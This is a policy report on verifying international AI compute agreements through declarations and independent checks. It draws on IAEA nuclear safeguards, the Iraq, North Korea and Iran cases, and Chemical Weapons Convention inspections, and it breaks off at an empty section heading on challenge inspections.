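# Verifying AI agreements: from declarations to a second layer of checks

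## What a declaration shows and what a second layer adds

AI verification means checking promises about artificial intelligence without relying only on the word of the party that made them. States and companies have begun to make such promises, but outsiders can judge most of them only by what the promiser chooses to report. Suppose a state signs an agreement and declares that it is running no AI training above an agreed size. A rival state that has also signed must decide whether to believe the declaration, and what it would have to check to find out whether it is true.

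A modern AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers, called weights. In training, computers process large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the weights until the model does its task well. In inference, they run the finished model to answer users' requests. Both kinds of job, or workload, run on AI chips, which are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Developers house these chips by the thousand in data centres. Compute is the amount of calculation the chips do, measured in operations or in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour).

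The agreed size would most naturally be a number of operations. For any training run, that number is the number of chips multiplied by the top speed of each chip, the share of that speed the run actually uses, and the length of the run. For example, 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, working at 40 per cent of it for 90 days, do about 3 × 10^25 operations. Thirty thousand of the same chips do as many in 30 days. So the rival needs to know how many chips the state has, what they were doing and for how long. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, uses a looser threshold. They call compute use "large-scale" if it is what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. They warn that checking anything much smaller could mean intruding on minor computer clusters and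 even consumer hardware.

Baker and colleagues also set out three steps in order: declaration, verification and enforcement. A declaration is a party's own report, made under an agreement, of what it has and does. Verification is independent work to find out whether the declaration is true and complete. Enforcement is whatever happens after a finding of non-compliance, from a request for clarification to sanctions. In this report, the declaration is the first layer and the independent checks are the second. (Baker and colleagues use "layer" more narrowly, for each of six kinds of check.) The operator is the party that runs the chips. The verifier, which could be a rival government or an international body, checks the operator's claims.

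Nuclear practice separates verification from enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes for violations and refers apparent ones to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) explains that verification has a technical part and a political part. Satellites and inspectors collect data, and analysts use it to work out what the other country is doing. Some doubt always remains, and political leaders then have to judge whether the country is complying.

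### Correct and complete

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the agreement covers. Both terms come from nuclear inspection. The IAEA's Model Additional Protocol (1997), which supplements a state's basic inspection agreement, gives inspectors access to certain sites to resolve questions about the "correctness and completeness" of what the state has told them. Completeness became urgent after 1991, when inspectors uncovered a hidden nuclear programme in Iraq.

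Suppose the state in the example lists three data centres and describes the work each one does. Following the scheme of Baker and colleagues, the rival has four possible violations to worry about. An entry may be false, for example, if a data centre listed as serving users is training a large model. An entry may be true and still describe a breach, if the state openly reports a run and hopes that nobody adds up the operations. Chips at a listed data centre may do extra, unreported work. The state may also own a fourth data centre that it never listed.

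The state is declaring that no forbidden run is taking place, so what it leaves out matters most. Everything it says about the three data centres can be accurate while the run goes on in a fourth. Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty, and the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) divides their task in much the same way. In a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, they try to detect the diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activity anywhere in the country. The two schemes are similar because Baker and colleagues built theirs by modifying an IAEA one.

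A state that wants to cheat will look for the easiest way to do it. Suppose the verifier has a 95 per cent chance of catching a false entry, a 90 per cent chance of catching extra work at a listed data centre, and a 20 per cent chance of finding an unlisted one. The state would build an unlisted data centre, so the overall chance of detection is about 20 per cent, and raising the 95 per cent to 99 would not change it. Baker and colleagues use this rule, that the overall chance of detection is the lowest of the separate chances, to look for the weak point in any proposal. They add that the rule fails when a state spreads violations that are each too small to notice over several routes. One remedy they suggest is a margin, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit.

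Even a perfect check would only confirm that the state kept to the limit. Setting a sensible limit is a separate problem that gets harder over time, because better chips and more efficient algorithms make a given capability cheaper to reach.

### Why the checks avoid the weights

Operators have strong reasons to refuse direct inspection of a state's AI models, because anyone who copies the file of weights gets the model without paying to train it. Baker and colleagues consider weights and algorithms an AI company's core intellectual property, which has economic value now and may have strategic value later. They consider the location of data centres far less sensitive. An enemy could use a list of sites to pick targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

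Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that states fear rivals will find and exploit weak points in their industrial or military systems. He also observes that AI developers generally give outside evaluators only "black box" access, so evaluators can question the model and read its replies but cannot examine its weights, algorithms or training data. Companies that withhold this much from evaluators they work with are unlikely to show it to inspectors from a rival state. Harack adds that people notice and remember things, whereas both sides can read computer code in advance to make sure that it stores and transmits only what the job requires.

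The verifier loses less from this refusal than one might expect, because weights are poor evidence for the claim in the example. They are the end product of training and contain no log of the operations that produced them. An operator could hand over a modest model for inspection while training a much larger one in another province. Stored data and algorithms are also easy to hide because they take up very little space, whereas thousands of AI chips need buildings and a great deal of electricity. But electricity has many other uses, so a verifier who tried to account for all of it would have to pry into the rest of the economy. Baker and colleagues conclude that verifiers should account for compute.

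Some agreements would also need to establish something about the model itself, such as whether it helps users make weapons. The usual proposal is to run an agreed test on a protected computer that releases only the result.

### What the nuclear record offers

People who write about AI verification borrow freely from nuclear history, and Panda and McKeon (2026) complain in *Trust, but P(verify)* that these writers often confuse two activities. The first is checking that a civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. The IAEA does this inside individual states, mainly to detect in good time any diversion of enough nuclear material to matter for a weapon. The second is checking limits that rival states have agreed between themselves, such as limits on missile numbers or nuclear tests. Such checking has no standard form. It can be very intrusive, as under the treaty that banned intermediate-range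 missiles, or wholly remote, as with the worldwide network of sensors that monitors for nuclear explosions.

A declaration about AI training partly resembles one made under an arms control treaty and partly one made under civilian nuclear inspection. Two rivals have agreed a limit, so each will want to judge the other's compliance for itself. But most of the chips would sit in commercial data centres doing lawful work, so routine checks would be more like inspecting power reactors than counting missiles. Which model a proposal follows matters because civilian inspection comes with a standing agency and routine reports, while rivals need to negotiate a protocol from scratch.

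Both traditions protect secrets unrelated to compliance mainly through managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits. Under the IAEA's Model Additional Protocol, a state can ask for such limits to protect commercial information or knowledge that would help others build weapons, but the limits must not stop the agency from getting credible assurance that nothing undeclared is going on at the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives more detail. The host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, or have the inspectors pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered or closed off has no connection with the suspected violation, perhaps by lifting part of the cover or letting an inspector look in from the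 doorway.

This bargain is harder to strike in a data centre. The host of an inspection at a chemical plant can shroud the computers because inspectors usually don't need to see them. In a data centre, inspectors need to examine the computers, and the same machine holds both the evidence of what it has been doing and the secrets the operator wants to keep. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, takes up an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side also exposes the other. Daley thinks AI makes this worse because better analytical software can extract more from the same logs, including secrets as well as violations.

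States can also watch from outside using national technical means, which are their own monitoring systems, such as photographic satellites, radar and electronic surveillance. These need no permission to enter, and treaties protect them. In New START, the 2010 *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* on strategic nuclear arms, each side promised not to interfere with the other's technical means or use concealment that would defeat them. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026), but the clause remains a useful pattern for an AI agreement. A large data centre and its power supply are visible from above, so satellites give the rival some chance of finding the fourth site. They cannot show whether the chips inside are training a model or answering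 customers' questions.

### A standard for judging the cases

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that an arms control agreement is only as strong as its verification, and that verification tools differ in strength. Comparing tools as different as a chemical inspection and a sensor on a power cable requires a common set of questions. Daley supplies most of them in discussing a case similar to the one here, an American–Chinese agreement that requires each side to declare any training run above a threshold and let the other monitor it. Slightly adapted, the questions are what a check lets the verifier see, what it misses, what secrets it leaks, how quickly it reveals a violation, and who accepts the result.

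Speed of detection deserves more attention than it usually gets. The United States has in the past called a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. With AI training, that time may be short. Under the Model Additional Protocol, states update most of their declarations by 15 May each year, covering the previous calendar year. On that timetable, if the 90-day run in the earlier illustration began on 1 January, the first report required to cover it would not be due until more than thirteen months after it finished. By then the weights would already exist, and copies could be anywhere. Nuclear inspectors can also request access at 24 hours' notice, and sometimes at two hours' notice. An AI agreement would need something at least as quick.

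Acceptance is the least technical of the five questions, and Panda and McKeon think that domestic and international politics have obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. The IAEA promises "credible" assurance and concedes that absolute assurance is impossible, so somebody always has to decide how much doubt is tolerable. Daley gives the example of the 1963 attempt to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides argued over on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much uncertainty that government would accept, not a seismologist's calculation. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that would have needed inspectors.

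## Nuclear safeguards: from declared material to undeclared sites

Iraq did with its nuclear programme what a state does when it truthfully declares three data centres and hides a fourth. In the 1980s, nuclear inspectors confirmed Iraq's declarations while its government worked on a bomb in nearby buildings. The IAEA rewrote much of its system afterwards, expanding it from accounting for material at declared plants to assessing whole countries. Iran has since shown that a state can still block most of this monitoring.

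### Checking what a state declares

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires every member except the five recognised nuclear powers to let the IAEA check that its nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Each state signs its own agreement with the agency, whose terms follow *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. These "comprehensive" agreements apply safeguards, the agency's accounting and inspection measures, to all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities. Their stated objective is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", along with deterrence through the risk of early detection.

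The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* gives numbers for "significant" and "timely". A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. That share is 0.7 per cent in natural uranium, up to about 5 per cent in ordinary reactor fuel and around 90 per cent in weapons-grade uranium. The time limit for detection depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into part of a bomb. The agency aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium within a month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

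The state accounts for its own nuclear material by dividing its plants into accounting zones, recording what enters and leaves each one, and reporting the figures to the agency. Inspectors then count items, weigh and sample some of them, and compare the results with the records. Between visits, the agency uses seals to show whether anyone has opened a container and cameras to show whether anyone has moved it. If nobody has done either, the last measurement still holds and inspectors don't need to repeat it. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge.

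States also wrote limits into the system. Under INFCIRC/153, the agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. It must read especially sensitive design documents on the state's premises if the state prefers not to send them. A state can turn down individual inspectors, though repeated refusals go to the agency's governing board. On routine visits, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points", where they can best measure or watch the material. In a 1989 study, the IAEA described its inspection goals as mainly confirming that a facility's records were correct, and doing so on time. Both goals concerned facilities that a state had already declared.

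### How a small diversion can hide

The central calculation is the material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

For example, a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel might start the year with 70 kilograms of plutonium, receive 800 and ship 790, so it should finish with 80. If staff secretly remove 8 kilograms during the year, which is one significant quantity, only 72 will be left at the year-end stocktaking. The balance is then 70 + 800 − 790 − 72 = 8 kilograms.

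With perfect instruments, those 8 kilograms would prove that something was wrong. But much of the plutonium in such a plant is in solution, and some of it clings to pipes or leaves with the waste. The agency's glossary gives an expected error of about 1 per cent of throughput for this kind of plant, which here is a standard deviation (the typical size of an error) of 8 kilograms. A plant with no theft would then appear to be missing 8 kilograms or more about one year in six. If inspectors raised the alarm only above 13 kilograms, they would have a false alarm at such a plant about one year in twenty, but they would catch an 8-kilogram theft only about one time in four. They would have a 95 per cent chance of catching a theft only if it reached about 26 kilograms, enough for three bombs by the agency's measure.

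Balancing the material account every month makes a sudden theft easier to detect, because a month's throughput is about 67 kilograms and a 1 per cent measurement error is less than a kilogram. A thief who took two-thirds of a kilogram a month would still stay within each month's error. Adding up the months would expose the theft if the errors were random, but not if one badly calibrated instrument caused the same error every time. The agency therefore reports a missing amount together with its margin of error, and uses seals and cameras to detect thefts that measurement could miss. Chip-hour accounting for AI has a similar margin of error.

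### Iraq before 1991

The balance covers only declared material, so refining it would not have exposed Iraq's undeclared work. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year to check the fuel for its research reactors, which they found where Iraq said it was. Elsewhere on the site, Iraqi scientists were experimenting with uranium enrichment and had separated a few grams of plutonium. The government was also building much larger enrichment plants at other locations. Inspectors had no routine right to enter any of these buildings because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them.

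The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the UN Security Council imposed far wider inspections. Even then, Iraq at first hid its equipment. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying away parts of the large electromagnetic machines that Iraq had built to enrich uranium. They also learned that after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had started a crash effort to make a single bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its inspected reactor fuel. Inspectors visited only every six months, so Iraq might have finished much of the work before anyone noticed that the fuel was missing. The agency had missed the undeclared programme, and its inspections at declared sites were too infrequent for the kind of material there.

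In early 1992 the agency's board strengthened safeguards in two ways under existing agreements. It reaffirmed that inspectors could request a "special inspection" at an undeclared location if the information from the state was inadequate. It also asked states to provide design information as soon as they decided to build a nuclear facility. The deadline had normally been 180 days before nuclear material arrived, by which time a plant could be nearly complete. The newer rule, known as modified Code 3.1, is part of the dispute with Iran.

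### South Africa and North Korea: checking a first declaration

When a comprehensive agreement takes effect, the state submits an initial report of all its nuclear material. If the state has run nuclear plants for years without inspection, the agency has no earlier figures to compare with the report. The agency faced this problem twice in quick succession.

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991. It had built six nuclear weapons and taken them apart, which it did not admit publicly until March 1993. Inspectors had to work out how much highly enriched uranium its pilot enrichment plant could have made since the late 1970s, and whether the declared stock matched. They went through years of operating records and interviewed staff, and South Africa let them visit places it had no obligation to open. In 1993 the IAEA concluded that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could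 have produced. This did not prove that South Africa had hidden nothing, and the work took about two years even though the government wanted to convince everyone that its declaration was complete.

In its initial report, sent in May 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The agency tested this claim by measuring how much of one isotope, plutonium-241, had decayed into another element, americium-241. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate, so the ratio between the two shows the date of the last separation. Samples from North Korea gave several dates, but its account allowed for only one. The composition of its nuclear waste did not match the declared plutonium either. North Korea had probably separated more than it had reported, but the agency could not tell from the samples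 how much.

American satellite photographs meanwhile showed two places that looked like undeclared waste stores, one of which North Korea appeared to have disguised. Waste from those stores might have settled the question. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of both, and North Korea refused. In March it announced that it would leave the NPT, which Article X of the treaty allows on three months' notice. It suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect. Analysis of a few grams of material had contradicted North Korea's account of events several years earlier, but the inspectors still could not enter the two sites.

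### The Additional Protocol

In 1993 the agency began drafting a wider set of powers, and in May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol. The text is in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Under the older agreements, states mostly declared nuclear material and the plants that held it. Under the Protocol, they also declare the use of every building on a nuclear site, uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, factories that make items such as centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, and their plans for the next ten years. A secret enrichment plant needs people, parts and ore, so the wider declarations give inspectors more places where they might find inconsistencies.

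Inspectors can then ask for complementary access under the Protocol. They usually have to give 24 hours' notice, but if they are already at a site for another visit and want to see a different building there, they need to give only two hours, or less in exceptional cases. Two hours' notice at Tuwaitha would have left Iraq little time to move heavy machinery. But the agency is not allowed to check the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically". It can choose places to visit at nuclear sites and mines without suspecting anything, while at most other locations it needs an unanswered question or an inconsistency, and it normally has to let the state explain first.

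Once inside, inspectors may take environmental samples. Enrichment and plutonium separation shed microscopic particles that settle on walls and equipment and are very hard to clean away. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth and seals the cloth in a bag, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in individual particles. A particle of uranium enriched to 60 per cent is hard to explain in a plant that has declared nothing above 5 per cent. Inspectors can ask to take these samples at any location they name. They cannot sample the air and soil of whole regions to look for unknown plants until the agency's board approves the method.

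The agency combines all this with satellite images, trade data and published research to judge the state as a whole. If it finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities, it draws the "broader conclusion" that *all* of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For a state without the Protocol, the IAEA concludes only that *declared* material did. The broader conclusion takes years to reach. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency had drawn it for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had both agreements in force. It withheld the conclusion from Ukraine because the war keeps inspectors away from some of the country's material, although it found nothing there to cause concern. The agency can therefore report uncertainty without accusing a state of wrongdoing.

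### Why the Protocol stayed voluntary

The NPT obliges its members to accept safeguards, and they met that obligation by signing agreements based on INFCIRC/153. The Protocol is a separate legal instrument, and the agency's board cannot impose new duties on a state that has not agreed to them. During the negotiations, even friendly governments such as Germany and Japan, which had large civilian nuclear industries, worried about commercial secrets and about carrying burdens that the nuclear powers would escape. Managed access, the arrangement for protecting secrets during a visit, helped win such states over.

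Other governments objected on principle. Brazil opposes making a voluntary measure the standard for everyone, according to a review of national positions by Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project. Brazil's leaders have argued that states without nuclear weapons should not take on more duties while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. Egypt has refused to accept further safeguards while Israel stays outside the NPT. South Africa has a Protocol and wants every state to adopt one, but it too regards the Protocol as voluntary. The draft final document of an NPT review conference described joining as "the sovereign decision of any State", and added that the Protocol becomes a legal obligation once in force.

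Brazil also wanted to keep its centrifuge design secret, so in 2004 it put panels around the machines at its Resende enrichment plant. After months of argument, the agency accepted a compromise that let inspectors see more of the surrounding pipes and connections while the centrifuges stayed hidden. Inspectors could follow the uranium going in and out without learning how the centrifuges worked. An inspector who had to account for AI computation without seeing the model's weights would need a similar arrangement.

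Many states have nevertheless joined. The IAEA counted 144 with a Protocol in force in mid-2025, and Guinea and Somalia joined in 2026, bringing the total to 146. These include the five recognised nuclear powers and India, whose versions leave out military activities. At the end of 2024, 47 states had a comprehensive agreement without a Protocol, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. A Protocol can also remain out of force for years after a state signs it. The board approved Algeria's Protocol in 2004 and Algeria signed it in 2018, but the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* shows no date of entry into force at the end of 2024.

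A smaller gap came from the "small quantities protocol", which states with very little nuclear material could sign to suspend most of the detailed inspection rules. This saved effort but made it hard for the agency to find out whether a state still qualified. In 2005 the agency's board decided that the protocol was a weakness and tightened its text. Fifteen states still had the original version at the end of 2024, and the agency draws no conclusions about them.

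### From a finding to sanctions

Enforcement begins with the inspectors, who belong to the agency's professional staff (the Secretariat), and then passes to two political bodies, the Board of Governors and the UN Security Council. Under Article XII.C of the agency's statute, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board, a group of 35 member states. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred, calls on the state to correct it, and reports the matter to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The agency's own penalties are mild. It can cut off technical help, ask for the return of equipment and suspend the state's membership rights. Only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, and any of its five permanent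 members can veto them.

Under INFCIRC/153, the Board can go to the Security Council even without proof of diversion, if the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". A state that blocks inspectors therefore cannot defend itself by pointing to the lack of evidence. Before acting, the Board must weigh how much assurance the agency has and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. The state cannot take this finding to arbitration, though it can take many other disputes over its agreement there.

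What happens after the inspectors' report depends on votes in the Board and the Security Council. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April 1993. China opposed sanctions, and the Council passed a resolution in May asking North Korea to cooperate. It imposed sanctions only in October 2006, after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. The Board reported Syria in 2011 over a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed four years earlier, and the Council took no action.

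### Iran and the 2015 deal

Iran went through the whole sequence. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that the country was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors arrived in 2003 and found that Iran had hidden nuclear work for many years. Britain, France and Germany first tried to negotiate, and Iran applied the Additional Protocol provisionally from December 2003. The Board found Iran non-compliant in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. Iran then stopped applying the Protocol. The Council demanded a halt to enrichment in July 2006 and imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after the revelation. Iran kept enriching uranium, and in 2009 it admitted to a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, shortly before Western leaders announced that their intelligence services had found it.

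The 2015 deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), gave Iran relief from sanctions in return for limits on its nuclear programme and much closer monitoring. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and hold no more than 300 kilograms of it. It also resumed the Additional Protocol. Inspectors began to track uranium from the mill onward and to monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts, which made it harder to equip a secret plant. If Iran contested a request to visit a site, a fixed procedure would settle the dispute within 24 days. This was slower than the Protocol's 24 hours, but it prevented Iran from delaying access indefinitely.

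The Security Council endorsed the deal in a resolution that the NPT Briefing Book (2026) reprints. It ended seven earlier resolutions once the IAEA confirmed, in January 2016, that Iran had taken its first steps. If a party to the deal complained of serious non-performance, the Council had 30 days to vote to *keep* sanctions relief. Without such a vote, the earlier resolutions and their sanctions would return. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore sanctions but not to block them.

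The monitoring worked, but it could not keep the deal in force. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but the United States left in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Protocol and modified Code 3.1, and soon afterwards it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. In June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment that the agency had installed under the deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges and some of their parts, and could not restore it. Inspectors could still measure uranium at the declared plants, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had made for use elsewhere.

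The agency was also still asking about past activity at several undeclared places in Iran, where its staff had found uranium particles that Iran never credibly explained. The IAEA's May assessment, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), brought these questions together. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran non-compliant for failing since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. It also found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June.

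### Inspectors' access since the strikes

The IAEA pulled its inspectors out for their safety, and in July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In August, Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism in the 2015 resolution to restore the old UN sanctions, which returned at the end of September. Russia and China do not accept that this was legal. An agreement signed in Cairo on 9 September was supposed to bring inspectors back to all declared facilities. Iran took no steps to carry it out, according to an IAEA report cited in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran formally ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA Board demanded more information about Iran's uranium.

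The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Director General's report of 4 June, shows the extent of the loss. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent when the bombing began. That contains up to about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The agency could no longer give the stockpile's size, composition or location. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the material, but not what the vehicles were carrying. The agency added that without the Protocol it could give no credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared material or activities.

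Inspectors still do not know exactly where one of Iran's 22 declared facilities is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran told the agency about the facility, a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the attacks began. Under modified Code 3.1, Iran would have had to send design information when it decided to build the plant. In February 2026 the agency offered to review the design documents at an office in Tehran instead of at the site, but Iran did not take up the offer.

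A second round of American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026 and again stopped inspections. On 10 June the Board passed a resolution, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. A year after the original finding of non-compliance, the resolution repeated it but set no date for sending the Security Council the formal report that Article XII.C requires. Later that month the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, had announced that inspections would go ahead. In October he was still asking for access, at the Security Council.

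*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that by November the agency had visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant in the previous quarter. The guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, but inspectors had not seen Iran's for about 17 months. Iran told the agency that it would not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026). It also objected to an American reward of up to 20 million dollars for information about its programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, repeated the demand, described in *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026), that the agency condemn the attacks before inspectors could return to the attacked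 sites.

Iran's complaint has some merit. INFCIRC/153 rests on the assumption that a state which opens its plants to inspectors will not have them bombed, and Iran's ambassador to the agency argued, in Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), that blaming Iran for the interruption reverses cause and effect. A government that expects another attack has reason to fear that the attacker will use inspectors' measurements to choose targets. But Iran has also kept inspectors out of ten declared facilities, besides the three units at Bushehr, that the 2025 strikes did not hit. No clause in its safeguards agreement allows it to suspend inspections, and the agency raised many of its questions about undeclared sites years before the war.

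If Iran lets inspectors back in, they will have to treat its next report much like an initial declaration rather than resume the old accounts. They will need to measure what they can reach, use records to estimate what the bombing buried or destroyed, and then decide whether any shortfall comes from bomb damage, measurement error or diversion. A shortfall of about 42 kilograms of the 60 per cent material, less than a tenth of the stock, would amount to one significant quantity.

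## The Chemical Weapons Convention: routine inspections, challenge inspections and Syria

The IAEA's power to look for undeclared sites comes mostly from the Additional Protocol, which each state can sign or refuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention includes a comparable power in the treaty itself, so every state that joins must accept it. The convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It opened for signature in January 1993, took effect on 29 April 1997 and now has 193 members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections. Its members meet as the Conference of the States Parties and elect a 41-member Executive Council. The permanent staff, called the Technical Secretariat, work under a Director-General.

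### Schedules, declarations and routine inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to declare any chemical weapons it holds and any production facilities it has had since 1946. It also puts every site where a state stores or destroys such weapons under systematic inspection and monitoring by instruments. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of that stock under OPCW supervision.

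Ordinary industry is harder to check, because many useful products share ingredients with poison gas. The convention lists chemicals in three schedules, with stricter rules for those that have fewer peaceful uses. Schedule 1 covers substances with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. A state may keep no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a weapon of the First World War that factories now use in huge quantities to make plastics. Separate rules cover plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because some of them could switch to making weapons.

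Small users are mostly exempt from reporting and inspection. For most Schedule 2 chemicals, a plant must report its activity if it handles more than 1 tonne a year, and inspectors can visit if it handles more than 10. For Schedule 3 chemicals, a plant must report if it produces more than 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors can visit if it produces more than 200. Inspectors give between 24 and 120 hours' notice, depending on the type of plant. According to the American Chemical Society, the visit starts with a briefing by the plant's staff that should last no more than three hours. The inspectors then compare the plant with its declaration and check that it isn't making Schedule 1 chemicals.

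India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention (2024) counted 383 inspections in the country by June 2024. The pandemic cut inspections there from 25 in 2019 to 7 in 2020. Worldwide, the OPCW used to make 241 industry inspections a year, and the UK government was still asking it to return to that number in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026). About 5,000 plants are open to inspection, so even at the old rate an average plant would be inspected about once every twenty years. Plants that handle the more dangerous chemicals are inspected more often. For the rest, routine inspection is more like a random tax audit than the IAEA's continuous accounting for nuclear material.

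### How industry came to accept inspectors

Chemical companies worried that inspectors would learn their formulas and production methods and pass them to competitors. In response, more than a dozen governments ran national trial inspections at working plants from the late 1980s, before there was a treaty, and reported the results to the negotiators in Geneva. The United States held its first in February 1989, at a chemical plant in West Virginia owned by Akzo. The trials suggested that inspectors could learn most of what they needed from a plant's layout, stocks, records and samples, without seeing the details of the process. Trade associations also helped draft the inspection rules, which gave the companies a say in what inspectors could ask for.

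Military and intelligence agencies had similar worries. In 1984 the United States proposed that countries could not refuse inspections of suspect sites. When the Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, American officials had to consider what Soviet inspectors might see in American laboratories and weapons plants. Managed access let them accept inspections and still protect their secrets. British officials tested it in trial challenge inspections at government sites. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) records their conclusion that inspectors could have some form of access to any building, however sensitive, if the staff prepared carefully. The officials also found that inspectors became suspicious of hosts who seemed too helpful.

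The convention's annex on confidentiality has the same legal force as the rest of the treaty. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements, and the Director-General can lift the legal immunity of anyone who leaks. In a challenge inspection, the host may also limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. An inspector can then learn that a tank holds no sarin without learning what is in it. The protected computers proposed for testing AI models would work on the same principle.

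The 1998 American law implementing the convention adds two exceptions that the convention does not contain. It forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad, and it lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. If other members adopted the same exceptions, any of them could block the inspections that mattered most.

Trade rules gave companies a commercial reason to want their governments to join the treaty. Members may not supply Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members, and since April 2000 they may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with them either. For Schedule 3 exports, the receiving country's government must certify the end use. The American chemical industry warned that it could lose about 600 million dollars a year in sales if the United States stayed out, and the Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect. Some proposals for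 AI would restrict chip sales to non-members in a similar way. The OPCW also gives countries a positive incentive to join by helping members with the peaceful uses of chemistry, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of lessons for AI agreements.

Neither inducement works on a government that wants chemical weapons badly enough. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are still not parties to the convention, and Syria stayed out for sixteen years while it built up an arsenal.

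### A challenge inspection, step by step

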